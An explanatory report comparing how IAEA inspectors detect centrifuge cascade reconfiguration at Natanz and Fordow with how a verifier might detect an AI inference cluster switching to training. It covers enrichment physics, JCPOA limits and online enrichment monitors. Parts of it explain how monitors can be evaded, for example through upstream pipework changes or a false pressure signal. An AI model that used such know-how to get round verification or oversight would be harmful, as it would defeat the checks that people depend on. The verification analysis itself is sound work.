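# Detecting cascade reconfiguration at Natanz and Fordow, compared with detecting an inference cluster's switch to training

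## What is a centrifuge cascade, and what does reconfiguring it change?

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in a quantity of uranium. Most nuclear power plants need fuel with a few percent uranium-235, and nuclear weapons usually need about 90 percent. The same machine, the gas centrifuge, can produce both. Iran enriched uranium at three plants: the main plant at Natanz (the Fuel Enrichment Plant, or FEP), a pilot plant on the same site (PFEP) and a plant under a mountain at Fordow (FFEP). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, inspected all three under its standing safeguards agreement with Iran and, from January 2016, also under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the plants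 and destroyed or badly damaged them, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Inspectors had to count Iran's centrifuges and know how Iran connected them, because an operator can change what a plant makes without adding machines. Similarly, the owner of an AI data center can put the same chips to a different use by regrouping them, and an outside verifier would have to detect the change.

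### From one machine to a cascade

Natural uranium is 99.28 percent uranium-238 and 0.71 percent uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234, according to *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 1990), a training manual for new IAEA inspectors. The enrichment level is the percentage of uranium-235. Uranium is classed as low-enriched below 20 percent and highly enriched at 20 percent or above.

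Uranium's isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a centrifuge plant separates them by weight, which requires a gas. The plant uses uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which is solid at room temperature and turns to vapor with mild heating. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in weight between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium. The difference is three mass units in about 350, or less than 1 percent.

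A centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins at very high speed inside an evacuated casing. The heavier gas molecules crowd toward the wall, and the lighter ones stay nearer the center. Scoops draw off two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 than the gas that went in and the other slightly poorer. A single machine enriches the gas by only a small step and handles only milligrams per second. Operators connect machines in series to raise the enrichment level and in parallel to raise the flow (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*).

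A stage is a set of centrifuges that work in parallel on the same step, and a cascade is a series of stages. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, each machine's enriched stream moves on to the next machine, and its depleted stream goes back to the previous one. Fresh gas, called the feed, enters partway along the cascade. Enriched gas leaves at the top as the product, and depleted gas leaves at the bottom as the tails.

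Pipes called headers carry these streams. A cascade header collects or distributes gas for a whole cascade. In a large plant, several cascade headers join a unit header, which serves a group of cascades called a unit. All of a unit's gas therefore passes through a few pipes, and an instrument on one of them can measure the combined output of thousands of machines.

How many stages does a cascade need? Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, use a round-number example in which each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to the rest of the uranium, nearly all of it uranium-238, by 1.2. In natural uranium that ratio is 0.71 to 99.29, or 0.00715. One stage lifts it to 0.00858, which corresponds to an enrichment level of 0.85 percent and is of no use to an ordinary power reactor. But the next stage multiplies the new ratio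 by 1.2 again, and so on up the cascade. Eleven stages multiply the original ratio by 1.2 to the eleventh power, which is 7.43:

0.00715 × 7.43 = 0.0531

0.0531 ÷ (1 + 0.0531) = 0.0505, or 5.05 percent

The enriched product is used for reactor fuel. Four more stages on the other side of the feed point remove uranium-235 from the depleted gas, leaving tails that contain 0.29 percent uranium-235.

Wood and colleagues give centrifuges a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5, but they compare a machine's product with its tails, while the example compares product with feed. On their measure, the example machine would have a factor of 1.44. Either way, the step is large by industry standards. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, had a factor of about 1.004. Whitaker shows that a plant with such a small step needs hundreds of stages to reach 3 percent, compared with roughly ten for a machine with a factor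 of 1.5.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early, which matters a good deal to inspectors. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). In an idealized calculation by Goldston and colleagues, turning 8 tonnes of natural uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one weapon takes about 5,000 SWU. Starting with 0.6 tonnes of uranium already enriched to 5 percent takes 1,200 SWU. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore done about three quarters of the work, mainly because it has already removed most of the uranium-238 and has far less material left to process.

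### Three ways to change what a plant makes

Cascade reconfiguration can mean changing the connections between centrifuges or between cascades, or changing how operators run the connected set. Some of these changes require more pipework than others, so there is more for an inspector to see.

The least visible method leaves the cascade as it is and changes the feed. Operators send the low-enriched product through the same cascade a second time, which is called batch recycling. Each stage still multiplies the isotope ratio by the same factor, so a higher starting ratio produces a higher final one. Wood and colleagues estimate that a cascade designed for reactor fuel could begin turning its own product into highly enriched uranium within days.

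Interconnecting cascades requires new pipework only between them, so that the product of one flows directly into another as feed. This raises the enrichment level, as a second stage does, because the gas passes through more multiplying steps before it leaves. It also reduces the quantity produced, since cascades that once worked side by side, each with its own product, now work on the same gas in turn. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) reports that in 2021 Iran began installing two cascades of its newer IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow, which were to feed uranium enriched to up to 5 percent directly into older IR-1 machines that produced 20 percent. In January 2023, Iran changed a connection between two cascades at Fordow without declaring it.

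Cascades connected in this way do not match each other well. Designers give some stages more machines than others to suit the feed they expect. When the feed is much richer, those proportions are wrong, and gas of different enrichment levels mixes inside the cascade, which undoes part of the separation. The connected cascades still work, but less efficiently, and Goldston and colleagues account for this loss in their calculations.

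An operator with more time could rebuild the cascade, connecting the same machines into a narrower, longer one with more stages. This is the most thorough change and the slowest to begin producing, but Wood and colleagues judge it more efficient than batch recycling. Glaser's *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (2008) simulates two of these routes, batch recycling and interconnection, as separate scenarios for a "breakout", a rush to weapons material before other states can react.

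None of these changes proves a weapons purpose. Research reactors usually run on uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, so an operator can have a civilian reason to enrich beyond the level of power-plant fuel. But an inspector can establish whether the plant still matches what the operator declared.

Once the operators have made a change, the gas adapts quickly. A cascade delivers its intended product only after gas has circulated long enough for each stage to reach its own enrichment level. This equilibrium time depends largely on how many stages there are and how long gas stays in each. Centrifuge cascades have few stages, and gas spends little time in each. The gas has to stay thin, because UF6 that condensed on the wall would unbalance and wreck the rotor. A machine therefore holds only a few grams, and Wood and colleagues calculate that fresh gas can replace all of it in less than an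 hour. Goldston and colleagues assume somewhat more, 10 grams of uranium in each machine and another 10 in the pipes around it. Even so, a cascade of a thousand machines would hold only 20 kilograms, about as much as it yields as product in a day.

They conclude that the gas would probably settle in much less time than the operators would need to alter the pipes and install new feed and withdrawal stations. Most of an inspector's warning time therefore comes from the time this work takes. Batch recycling requires very little of it, so it gives inspectors little of that warning.

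### What one reconfigured unit could yield

Goldston and colleagues use a hypothetical "reference" plant from earlier safeguards work to estimate how much time inspectors would have at a large commercial plant. The reference plant has eight units of ten cascades each and a capacity of 4 million SWU a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. Urenco USA's plant in New Mexico is about the same size, with 64 cascades and a capacity of about 4.3 million SWU a year, according to Power Magazine.

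In this scenario, the operator reconfigures one unit to make weapons-grade uranium, and the other seven keep producing the 5 percent material that now feeds it. Output is measured in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the IAEA's measure for roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one nuclear explosive, here 26.9 kilograms of uranium at 94 percent. The reconfigured unit would yield 12 significant quantities a month for as long as natural uranium kept arriving. With ten days of stored production to draw on as well, the figure would be 17.

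Goldston and colleagues offer these rough numbers only as a qualitative guide. The numbers leave out the time needed to change the pipes and let the gas settle, which together could "perhaps" take days. They also depend heavily on the supply of enriched feed. A single-unit plant with one month of its own product in store would make 1.7 significant quantities in three days and then run out. The estimate is still much more cautious than the idealized calculation the paper starts with, giving about half the production rate and a sixth of the total from a given stockpile.

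Even if the true figures are much lower, inspectors have reason to care about speed. The stated aim of IAEA safeguards is timely detection, which means detecting misuse early enough for governments to act and for the risk of discovery to deter it. At 12 significant quantities a month, an inspector visiting every four weeks could arrive after the plant had made enough material for several weapons. *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Walker and Goldston, 2017) simulated misuse step by step, including the transitional period before the cascades settle, and also found timely detection a challenge at large modern plants. Both papers propose instruments that would monitor the plant between visits.

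Researchers disagree about whether such measures can be enough. Wood and colleagues argued in 2008 that rapid breakout leaves safeguards largely ineffective, because a state could have its material before any political response took shape. Goldston (2025), in *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?*, is more hopeful. He thinks modified versions of the JCPOA's restrictions and monitoring may make it possible for all states to enrich on a commercial scale and more fully meet their treaty obligations. The restrictions on the plant would give other states time to respond, which monitoring instruments alone cannot do.

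The reference plant is far larger than anything Iran has built. The JCPOA left Iran with 5,060 installed IR-1 centrifuges, which Voûte and Lincy put at about 0.8 SWU a year each, or some 4,000 SWU a year in total, a thousandth of the reference plant's capacity. Iran expanded greatly afterward, and shortly before the bombing the IAEA counted 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 machines, according to Iran International. Yet the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) estimates Iran's total installed capacity in early 2025 at only about 58,800 SWU a year, a little more than that of one of the reference plant's eighty cascades.

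So the figures of 12 and 17 a month do not directly describe Natanz or Fordow. The idealized 5,000 SWU per weapon gives a better sense of scale there. Starting from natural uranium, the 5,060 machines would have needed well over a year to produce one significant quantity, and the plants of early 2025 would have needed about a month. A stock of enriched uranium shortens both times, and by August 2021 Iran was producing uranium enriched to up to 60 percent at the pilot plant. The physics is the same at either scale, since small cascades also hold little gas and settle fast.

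### The corresponding change in a data center

Training is the computation that adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. A cluster is a group of AI chips joined by a fast network. An inference cluster handles users' requests, often with many small groups of chips each running a copy of a model, while a large training job can occupy thousands of synchronized chips. An operator can use the scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, to move chips from serving users to a single training job. Regrouping the same chips changes the work they do, much as reconnecting the same centrifuges in a cascade changes the enrichment level of the uranium they produce.

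## What did the JCPOA and Iran's safeguards agreement require of the cascades?

Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to describe each plant at Natanz and Fordow to the IAEA and to announce design changes beforehand, but sets no limit on the enrichment level or on how Iran connects its centrifuges. The JCPOA added such limits for ten or fifteen years. To meet several of these limits, Iran had to remove pipes, weld them together or fill them with resin.

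### The duty to declare a change

Iran's safeguards agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974, decades before Iran had an enrichment plant. Article 43 of *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974) lists the design information that Iran must give the IAEA for each facility. This includes the facility's purpose and nominal capacity, the layout of its important equipment, and the form, location and flow of nuclear material. The operator supplies the information in a design information questionnaire (DIQ). At an enrichment plant, the flow of material includes its route from one cascade to another, so the DIQ should show any connections between cascades.

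Under Article 46, the IAEA uses the design information questionnaire (DIQ) to choose where to measure material and where to apply seals and cameras. Article 48 lets it send inspectors to compare the plant with the DIQ, a check called design information verification (DIV). If the operator later pipes one cascade's product into another, the measurement points, seals and cameras may be in the wrong places.

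Article 45 is meant to prevent this. It requires Iran to give the IAEA design information on any "modification relevant for safeguards purposes" "sufficiently in advance for the safeguards procedures to be adjusted when necessary". The article doesn't set a number of days, list the relevant modifications, or give the IAEA a veto. Once Iran has given proper notice, it may make the change, and the inspectors have to adapt. If Iran gives no notice, the IAEA still cannot halt the plant, but its Board of Governors can call on Iran to take urgent action (Article 18) and can report the matter if inspectors are unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons (Article 19).

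Inspections can show that a DIQ needs updating, as happened at the main Natanz plant. Iran had given detailed designs for one production hall there but not for the other, Hall B. During a DIV on 11 August 2012, inspectors noticed that preparatory work had started in Hall B, and twelve days later the IAEA wrote to ask for an updated DIQ, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012).

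### Connected cascades before 2015

Iran first tested the limits of Article 45 at the pilot plant in February 2010, when it prepared to enrich uranium to 20 percent in a single cascade. The main change was the feed, which would now be low-enriched uranium from the main plant. The IAEA cited Article 45 and asked Iran not to start until the agency had adjusted its safeguards. Inspectors arrived at the pilot plant on 10 February and learned that Iran had begun feeding the cascade the evening before. The IAEA (2010) reported Iran's explanation that this was for passivation, a preliminary treatment of the equipment with the gas. The inspectors also heard that 20 percent material would follow within a few days. The IAEA later called the period of notice "insufficient", in a passage quoted in BASIC's *Iran announces it will enrich uranium to higher level*.

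In March 2010 Iran told the IAEA that it would connect a second cascade to the first to extract more uranium-235 from the depleted gas. According to its May 2010 report, the IAEA replied that this was a new and significant development in the plant's design and operation. Iran began feeding the connected pair on 13 July 2010. On Iran's account, the connection was meant to waste less uranium, since one cascade could already reach 20 percent from that feed.

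Iran used connected cascades at Fordow from the start. It began feeding the first pair on 14 December 2011, and by August 2012 it was running two pairs, which enriched uranium from 3.5 percent to up to 20 percent. By then Iran had finished installing eight other cascades there but was not feeding them. The IAEA's 2012 report gives Iran's estimates that the two pairs had produced about 65 kilograms of UF6 at the higher enrichment level and the pilot plant about 124 kilograms.

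The IAEA did not treat a declared connection between cascades as a breach of the safeguards agreement. It concluded in the same report that the pilot plant, with its two connected cascades, had operated as Iran had declared in the DIQ. For Fordow, it had received an initial DIQ and three revisions, but it still wanted Iran to explain why the plant's purpose had changed. All this enrichment did conflict with several UN Security Council resolutions adopted between 2006 and 2010, which required Iran to suspend enrichment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) recounts.

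The DIQ also gave inspectors a declared enrichment level to compare with their measurements. A single reading above that level was a reason to ask questions, but it could have an innocent explanation. Swipe samples from Fordow contained particles enriched above 20 percent, more than Iran had declared. Iran's explanation was "not inconsistent" with the IAEA's assessment, and the gas in the product cylinder measured 19.2 percent. The two sides discussed how to avoid such brief overshoots. At the main plant, where the declared limit was 5 percent, the IAEA attributed a few high particles to a known effect of starting up a cascade.

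Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent on 20 January 2014 under an interim deal, as the IAEA (2016) confirmed when that deal ended. The pipework that could join Fordow's cascades was still in place when negotiators finished the JCPOA in July 2015.

### What the JCPOA did to the pipes

Iran agreed the JCPOA with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union, a group the text calls the E3/EU+3. Annex I of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) sets different technical limits for each of the three plants.

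Paragraph 27 of the JCPOA allowed Iran to keep no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at the main Natanz plant, in no more than 30 cascades "in their current configurations", for ten years. The quoted words barred Iran from connecting the same 30 cascades to one another, which a limit on numbers alone would have allowed. Paragraph 27 does not define a configuration, so inspectors would have had to judge any change against the design information questionnaire (DIQ) and what they had already seen in the hall. Paragraph 28 capped enrichment at 3.67 percent for fifteen years.

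Under paragraph 29, Iran had to store the excess centrifuges in Hall B under continuous IAEA monitoring, along with UF6 pipework, valves, pressure sensors and sub-headers, the smaller pipes that branch off a header. About 10,000 IR-1 machines and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m went into storage, according to *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017). Iran could remove an IR-1 from storage only to replace a failed machine, one for one, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure.

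The pilot plant was harder to restrict, because Iran was allowed to keep testing new centrifuges there with uranium, and a test cascade separates isotopes like any other. Paragraph 39 therefore required Iran, for ten years, to recombine the enriched and depleted streams of its IR-6 and IR-8 cascades through welded pipes, so that it could withdraw neither. Mixing the streams gives uranium of the same enrichment level as the feed. The JCPOA also had the IAEA verify the welds. Iran had already been recombining the streams voluntarily before the agreement. In the summer of 2012, it fed about 24 kilograms of natural and depleted UF6 through the plant's research area and withdrew no enriched uranium.

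Paragraph 41 covered Cascades 1 and 6, which Iran had connected in 2010. Iran had to remove the UF6 pipework from Cascade 6. It could leave Cascade 1's machines in place, but had to remove their rotors and inject epoxy resin into the cascade's sub-headers and its feed, product and tails pipes. An operator can reinstall pipes that have been removed and stored, but has to replace pipes filled with hardened resin.

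The strictest terms applied to Fordow, where paragraph 45 ruled out all enrichment and all nuclear material for fifteen years. Iran could keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges in one wing, or 174 in each of six cascades. Two of the cascades, which had never contained UF6, were for making stable isotopes of other elements, and Iran had to disconnect them from the main feed header. Iran could keep all the equipment in the other four "except for pipework that enables crossover tandem connections" (paragraph 46.2), meaning the pipes that connect cascades to each other. Iran also had to clear the other wing, including the stations where gas enters and leaves the plant.

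The IAEA's *January 2016 Board Report* (2016) certified the first round of this work on 16 January 2016, which became the JCPOA's Implementation Day. The IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed the crossover pipework from the four cascades. Iran had another year to move all of Fordow's surplus equipment to Natanz, and inspectors verified on 15 January 2017 that it had done so (Amano, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran*).

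### Why remove a pipe instead of promising not to use it?

Paragraph 46.2 covers the pipes joining Fordow's cascades, even though no uranium is allowed there, because the negotiators had to consider what would happen if Iran broke the uranium ban. With the crossover pipes in place, Iran could have brought in low-enriched uranium and run the cascades in connected pairs, as it had in 2012. Without them, it would have had to install pipes first.

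The piping is the slow part of reconfiguring a cascade. Operators need replacement pipes and must fit them tightly enough for the cascade to hold its vacuum. Taking the old pipes out of storage disturbs items that the IAEA is monitoring, while newly made pipes still have to be installed in a hall that inspectors may visit on any day.

A ban on installing a pipe is much easier to verify than a ban on using one, because an inspector only has to show that the pipe exists. An idle pipe and one in use can look the same from outside, so inspectors have to measure the gas or check the valves to verify a ban on use, and the operator can call an open valve a mistake. Under paragraph 31, Iran could install enrichment-related infrastructure only at the places and for the activities that the JCPOA specified. A new crossover pipe would therefore have been a violation as soon as Iran installed it, even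 if no gas had passed through it.

Removing the pipes between cascades might cause a delay of only days, by Goldston and colleagues' rough estimate, so it helps only if inspectors visit often. It also does not prevent batch recycling, which needs no such pipes. To guard against batch recycling, the JCPOA relied on limiting the available material, by capping Iran's stock of low-enriched UF6 at 300 kilograms (paragraph 56), and on measuring the enrichment level.

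### Monitors, seals and daily access

Paragraph 67.1 of the JCPOA obliged Iran to permit "on-line enrichment measurement" and electronic seals that report their status to inspectors. The measurement was done by an online enrichment monitor (OLEM), a sealed instrument on a pipe that continuously measures the enrichment level of the gas inside. Iran also had to help the IAEA automatically collect the instruments' recordings and send them to an IAEA workspace at each nuclear site. The paragraph does not provide for sending the data out of the country, which implies that inspectors would be nearby.

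The next two paragraphs required Iran to issue inspectors long-term visas, provide them with working space, and raise the number it accepted to between 130 and 150 within nine months. Iran also had to grant access as often as daily, at the IAEA's request, to the relevant buildings at Natanz (paragraph 71) and to Fordow (paragraph 51). Paragraph 70 required continuous monitoring of the stored centrifuges and pipework. These duties were to last fifteen years, except those in paragraph 67, which were to last "15 years or longer".

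The IAEA has weaker rights under the safeguards agreement alone. Article 75 lets it install its own instruments and apply seals if Iran has agreed and the two sides have written this into the Subsidiary Arrangements, a separate document that sets out how the agreement works in practice. Article 76 limits routine inspections to the operator's records and the "strategic points" named in the same document. For anything more, the IAEA needs a special inspection and has to consult Iran first.

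### Modified Code 3.1

Modified Code 3.1, a clause of the Subsidiary Arrangements, became the subject of a separate dispute. Article 42 leaves the deadline for reporting a new plant to these arrangements and requires only that the state provide design information as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. A state could meet that standard even if the building was already finished. Modified Code 3.1 requires the information much earlier, as soon as the state decides to build, as Chin and Lincy explain.

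In 2010, Security Council resolution 1929 required Iran to apply modified Code 3.1. In paragraph 65 of the JCPOA, Iran undertook to implement the code fully "as long as the Safeguards Agreement remains in force", with no ten- or fifteen-year limit. But Iran later treated the code as another voluntary part of the deal. According to the IAEA (2021), Iran listed it, along with the monitoring technologies and the extra access, among the JCPOA measures it would stop from 23 February 2021.

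The text of the safeguards agreement weighs against that reading. Article 39 lets Iran and the IAEA change the Subsidiary Arrangements "by agreement" and has no procedure for either to change them alone. The argument matters most for plants that inspectors do not yet know about. Article 45 applies to a new pipe at Fordow, a plant Iran had declared long before, whichever version of the code is in force.

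### Which duties outlast the JCPOA?

| Duty | Source | Duration in the text |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 IR-1 machines at the main plant, in their current configurations | JCPOA, paragraph 27 | 10 years |
| Recombined streams in the pilot plant's test cascades | JCPOA, paragraph 39 | 10 years |
| Enrichment level of at most 3.67 percent | JCPOA, paragraph 28 | 15 years |
| No uranium and no crossover pipework at Fordow | JCPOA, paragraphs 45 and 46 | 15 years |
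| Online enrichment monitors and electronic seals | JCPOA, paragraph 67 | 15 years or longer |
| Daily access on request | JCPOA, paragraphs 51 and 71 | 15 years |
| Early design information on new plants | Modified Code 3.1; JCPOA, paragraph 65 | As long as the safeguards agreement is in force |
| Advance notice of design changes | Safeguards agreement, Article 45 | As long as Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
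| DIVs and routine inspections | Safeguards agreement, Articles 48 and 72 | As long as Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Even if every party had kept to the deal, the ten-year limits would have ended in January 2026 and the fifteen-year limits would end in January 2031, counting from Implementation Day. After that, as Chin and Lincy point out, Iran could have enriched uranium at Fordow again, to any level. It could also have put the crossover pipes back, as long as it told the IAEA first.

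Iran stopped observing the limits well before those dates, but it kept making declarations. It told the IAEA that it might run Fordow's six IR-1 cascades singly or as three connected pairs, which the JCPOA would have forbidden but the safeguards agreement allows. The undeclared change at Fordow in January 2023 breached Article 45.

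## How does an online enrichment monitor work, and which changes can it miss?

An online enrichment monitor (OLEM) measures the enrichment level of the gas in one pipe, so it can detect a cascade reconfiguration only if that level changes. If a plant declared at 3.67 percent began sending 20 percent product through the pipe, the reading would rise more than fivefold. The reading would probably not change if the operators connected two cascades differently but the gas still came out at the declared enrichment.

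The instrument's main advantage is speed. Before 2016, inspectors at Natanz relied on samples, which the IAEA says took three weeks or longer to collect and analyze, mostly because they had to travel from Iran to its laboratories in Austria. Wood and colleagues thought batch recycling could begin yielding highly enriched uranium within days. US national laboratories developed the OLEM, originally to check an American-Russian agreement on diluting highly enriched uranium, according to *OLEM* (2016), by the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The IAEA already wanted such an instrument for enrichment plants, and it sped up the work because of the JCPOA.

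### From gamma rays to an enrichment level

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and many of them pass through the wall of a steel pipe. The online enrichment monitor (OLEM) counts them with a sodium iodide crystal mounted outside the pipe. A collimator, which is a shield with an opening, restricts the detector's view. Nobody has to cut into the pipe or bring in a radioactive source.

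The gamma-ray count alone does not give the enrichment level. As NNSA explains, it depends on both the share of uranium-235 and the amount of gas in the pipe, so twice as much gas at the same enrichment level gives twice the count. The monitor therefore also calculates the gas density from the pressure and temperature. The temperature sensors sit on the outside of the pipe, under insulation that shields them from the room air.

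March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, give the formula:

enrichment level = K × (R − B) ÷ ρ

R is the count rate at the detector, B is the background (the part of the count rate that does not come from the gas), and ρ is the density of the gas. K is a calibration constant that holds only for one combination of pipe type, detector arrangement and counting method. In tests, the instrument typically counted for ten minutes at a time, recorded the pressure and temperature about every ten seconds, and averaged them over those ten minutes.

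Suppose the pipe holds gas at 3.67 percent, the JCPOA limit, and the pressure and temperature stay constant. If the net count, R − B, rises by 20 percent, so does the reading:

3.67 × 1.20 = 4.40 percent

If the density also rises by 20 percent, the two changes cancel:

3.67 × 1.20 ÷ 1.20 = 3.67 percent

If the pipe holds more gas at the same enrichment, the monitor correctly shows no change. But because the monitor uses the gas density to calculate enrichment, an error in the density directly causes an error in the calculated enrichment.

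Earlier header monitors dealt with density in other ways or needed less precision. Inspectors used the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor at a diffusion plant in Ohio to confirm that the United States was diluting highly enriched uranium. The monitor measured total uranium directly, using a cobalt-57 source to make the uranium emit X-rays, as *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes. The Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO) indicated only whether a single cascade was making highly enriched uranium. It measured gas at only a few torr (atmospheric pressure is about 760 torr). The OLEM is designed for the other side of the header pump, where the gas is at roughly 40 torr and its higher density gives a stronger signal.

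### Background and deposits

Much of the count comes from sources other than the gas in the pipe. With the constant that March-Leuba and colleagues measured, gas at 3.67 percent enrichment and about 45 torr would produce 15 counts a second in the wider of their two energy ranges. Their background setting for that range is 20 counts a second. If the count from the gas rose 20 percent, from 15 to 18, the total would rise less than 9 percent, from 35 to 38.

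The background comes from other uranium in the room and from solid uranium deposits on the inside of the pipe. Part of the room's contribution can be estimated from gamma rays of higher energy, between 250 and 400 keV, since some of these lose energy on the way and end up in the range the monitor uses. The deposits are a harder problem because their uranium-235 emits gamma rays at the same energies as the uranium-235 in the gas.

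The software separates the gas's counts from the background by comparing measurements at different pressures. When the density of the gas halves, its counts also halve, while those from the deposits and the room stay the same. In the example, the total falls from 35 counts a second to 27.5. A straight line through these two points reaches 20 at zero density, which is the background, and the slope of the line is proportional to the enrichment level. The instrument fits the line to many measurements using linear regression.

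The monitor can separate the signal of the gas from the background only if the gas pressure varies enough. In a working plant, the pressure changes when operators attach or remove cylinders at the withdrawal stations. These disturbances make measurement awkward, but they provide variation that the software can fit. In *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-line Enrichment Monitor*, Smith, Jarman and colleagues (2016) call separating gas from background the key measurement challenge. They built a simulator to study difficult conditions, including weak pressure changes and large shifts in the background.

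If the pressure hardly changes, inspectors can use another method, which relies on the operator's declaration. They take one measurement, assume that the gas has the declared enrichment level, and attribute the remaining counts to background. The first reading therefore always matches the declaration. Later readings can show a change from the declared level, but inspectors need other evidence, such as a gas sample, to confirm that the declared level was correct at the start. The IAEA said in 2016 that it would keep taking some samples at Natanz because laboratory analysis is more precise.

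Deposits can also grow after the inspectors have set the background. In the example above, new deposits that added three counts a second would raise the reading from 3.67 to 4.40 percent, just as a real increase in enrichment would. Analysts can correct the data afterward, but this takes expert time and adds uncertainty. An alarm is therefore a reason to take a sample or look at the pipe, but it does not by itself prove that the operator has exceeded the limit.

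### How accurate is it?

In August 2014 March-Leuba and colleagues tested the instrument on a pipe loop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Over two weeks they circulated UF6 at five enrichment levels (0.71, 2.97, 4.62, 6.0 and 93.7 percent) and changed the pressure in steps. They derived the calibration constant from the 4.62 percent gas, which gave the most consistent data, and used the other four to check it.

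The stated uncertainty of the constant ranges from 1.3 to 2.6 percent of its value, depending on how the software converts the gamma-ray spectrum into a count. For the wide energy range it is 2.3 percent, or about 0.08 percentage points on a reading of 3.67 percent. Random variation in the counts adds to this uncertainty. With 15 counts a second from the gas and 20 from the background, a ten-minute measurement would vary by about 1.6 percent, and an hour's average by about 0.7 percent.

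The team describes the constant as consistent across all five levels, but their table of counts shows more spread. For the 6.0 percent gas at the highest pressure, the constant for the wide range gives about 5.5 percent, while a method that uses only the main peak gives 6.0. For the 93.7 percent gas, the wide range gives values 4 to 11 percent too high. Part of this error comes from the pressure, which the team knew only to within about 1 torr. They ran that gas at between 6 and 15 torr, and at 6 torr an error of 1 torr changes the calculated density by about 16 percent.

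The same report includes two sets of simulated data for gas enriched to 5 percent, each with a known artificial background, shaped like a wave in one and a step in the other. The software recovered average enrichments between 4.98 and 5.01 percent. However, the simulation varied the pressure between 10 and 50 torr, which helps the regression, and a plant running steadily may not provide as much variation.

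Evidence from working plants is less detailed. Ely, Lebrun and colleagues (2014), in *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*, mention a field trial of prototypes and describe the measurements as precise. After the first deployment, Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues (2016), in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*, reported better precision than earlier online meters. A related instrument that Los Alamos tested with Urenco, the European enrichment company, normally had an error below 1 percent of the reading, according to *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP*, which also lists apparently unexplained "jumps" among the drawbacks. That instrument captured the pressure signal differently, so the figure does not apply directly to the OLEM.

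None of these errors matters much for the most worrying changes. At constant density, raising enrichment from 3.67 to 20 percent multiplies the net count by 5.4, and raising it to 60 percent multiplies the count by 16. A drift from 3.67 to 3.75 percent would breach the JCPOA's limit, but it is about the size of the calibration uncertainty, so inspectors would need a laboratory sample to establish it.

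### The enclosure and the pressure signal

An instrument that stays in the operator's plant for months has to show whether anyone has interfered with it. The IAEA put the components of the Natanz monitor in sealed boxes, connected them with special tubing, and used a paint that makes tampering visible. A computer in a sealed cabinet on the site calculates and stores the results and encrypts the data it transmits. The system can run on batteries if the power fails. These measures are tamper-indicating: they are designed to leave evidence of interference but cannot physically stop it. They protect only the instrument, so an operator could still change the pipework upstream without breaking a seal.

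The pressure signal is a weaker point because it may come from outside the sealed system. The OLEM design allows either a dedicated IAEA sensor or a device that picks up the signal from one of the operator's gauges. *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*, a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, says that the design at the time assumed a signal shared with the operator and that the IAEA wanted an independent measurement. Tyler (2020) reports in *Centrifuge Sentries* that the pressure data generally come from instruments the operator controls.

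In the worked example, if the gas rose to 4.40 percent and the pressure signal was 20 percent too high, the monitor would still report 3.67 percent. A faulty gauge could cause this error as easily as a dishonest operator, even with the gamma-ray detector working correctly. Inspectors can compare the reading with a sample or check the gauge against their own instrument.

It is unclear how far this applied at Natanz. The IAEA lists pressure and temperature sensors among the monitor's parts and says that all the enclosures were under its seal, but it does not say whether the pressure signal came from an Iranian gauge.

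Researchers at Los Alamos have tried to remove the dependence by measuring the pressure from outside the pipe. A pipe expands very slightly when the pressure inside it rises, and their prototype detects this expansion with a laser and an optical fiber. By 2020 it could measure pressure to about 5 percent, and the team was aiming for 1 percent or better, Tyler writes. A 5 percent pressure error alone would make an enrichment reading of 3.67 percent uncertain by almost 0.2 of a percentage point, which would be too coarse for enforcing the limit but good enough to expose a large false signal.

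### Where the monitors stood

The IAEA installed its first OLEM at the main Natanz plant, the FEP, in January 2016, shortly before Implementation Day. It measured gas in the pipes that carry UF6 out of the cascades, and the IAEA says it can also monitor the gas going in. The IAEA refers to "key points" but does not identify the individual headers. Lebrun and colleagues mention an initial installation of several detector units, presumably the one at Natanz.

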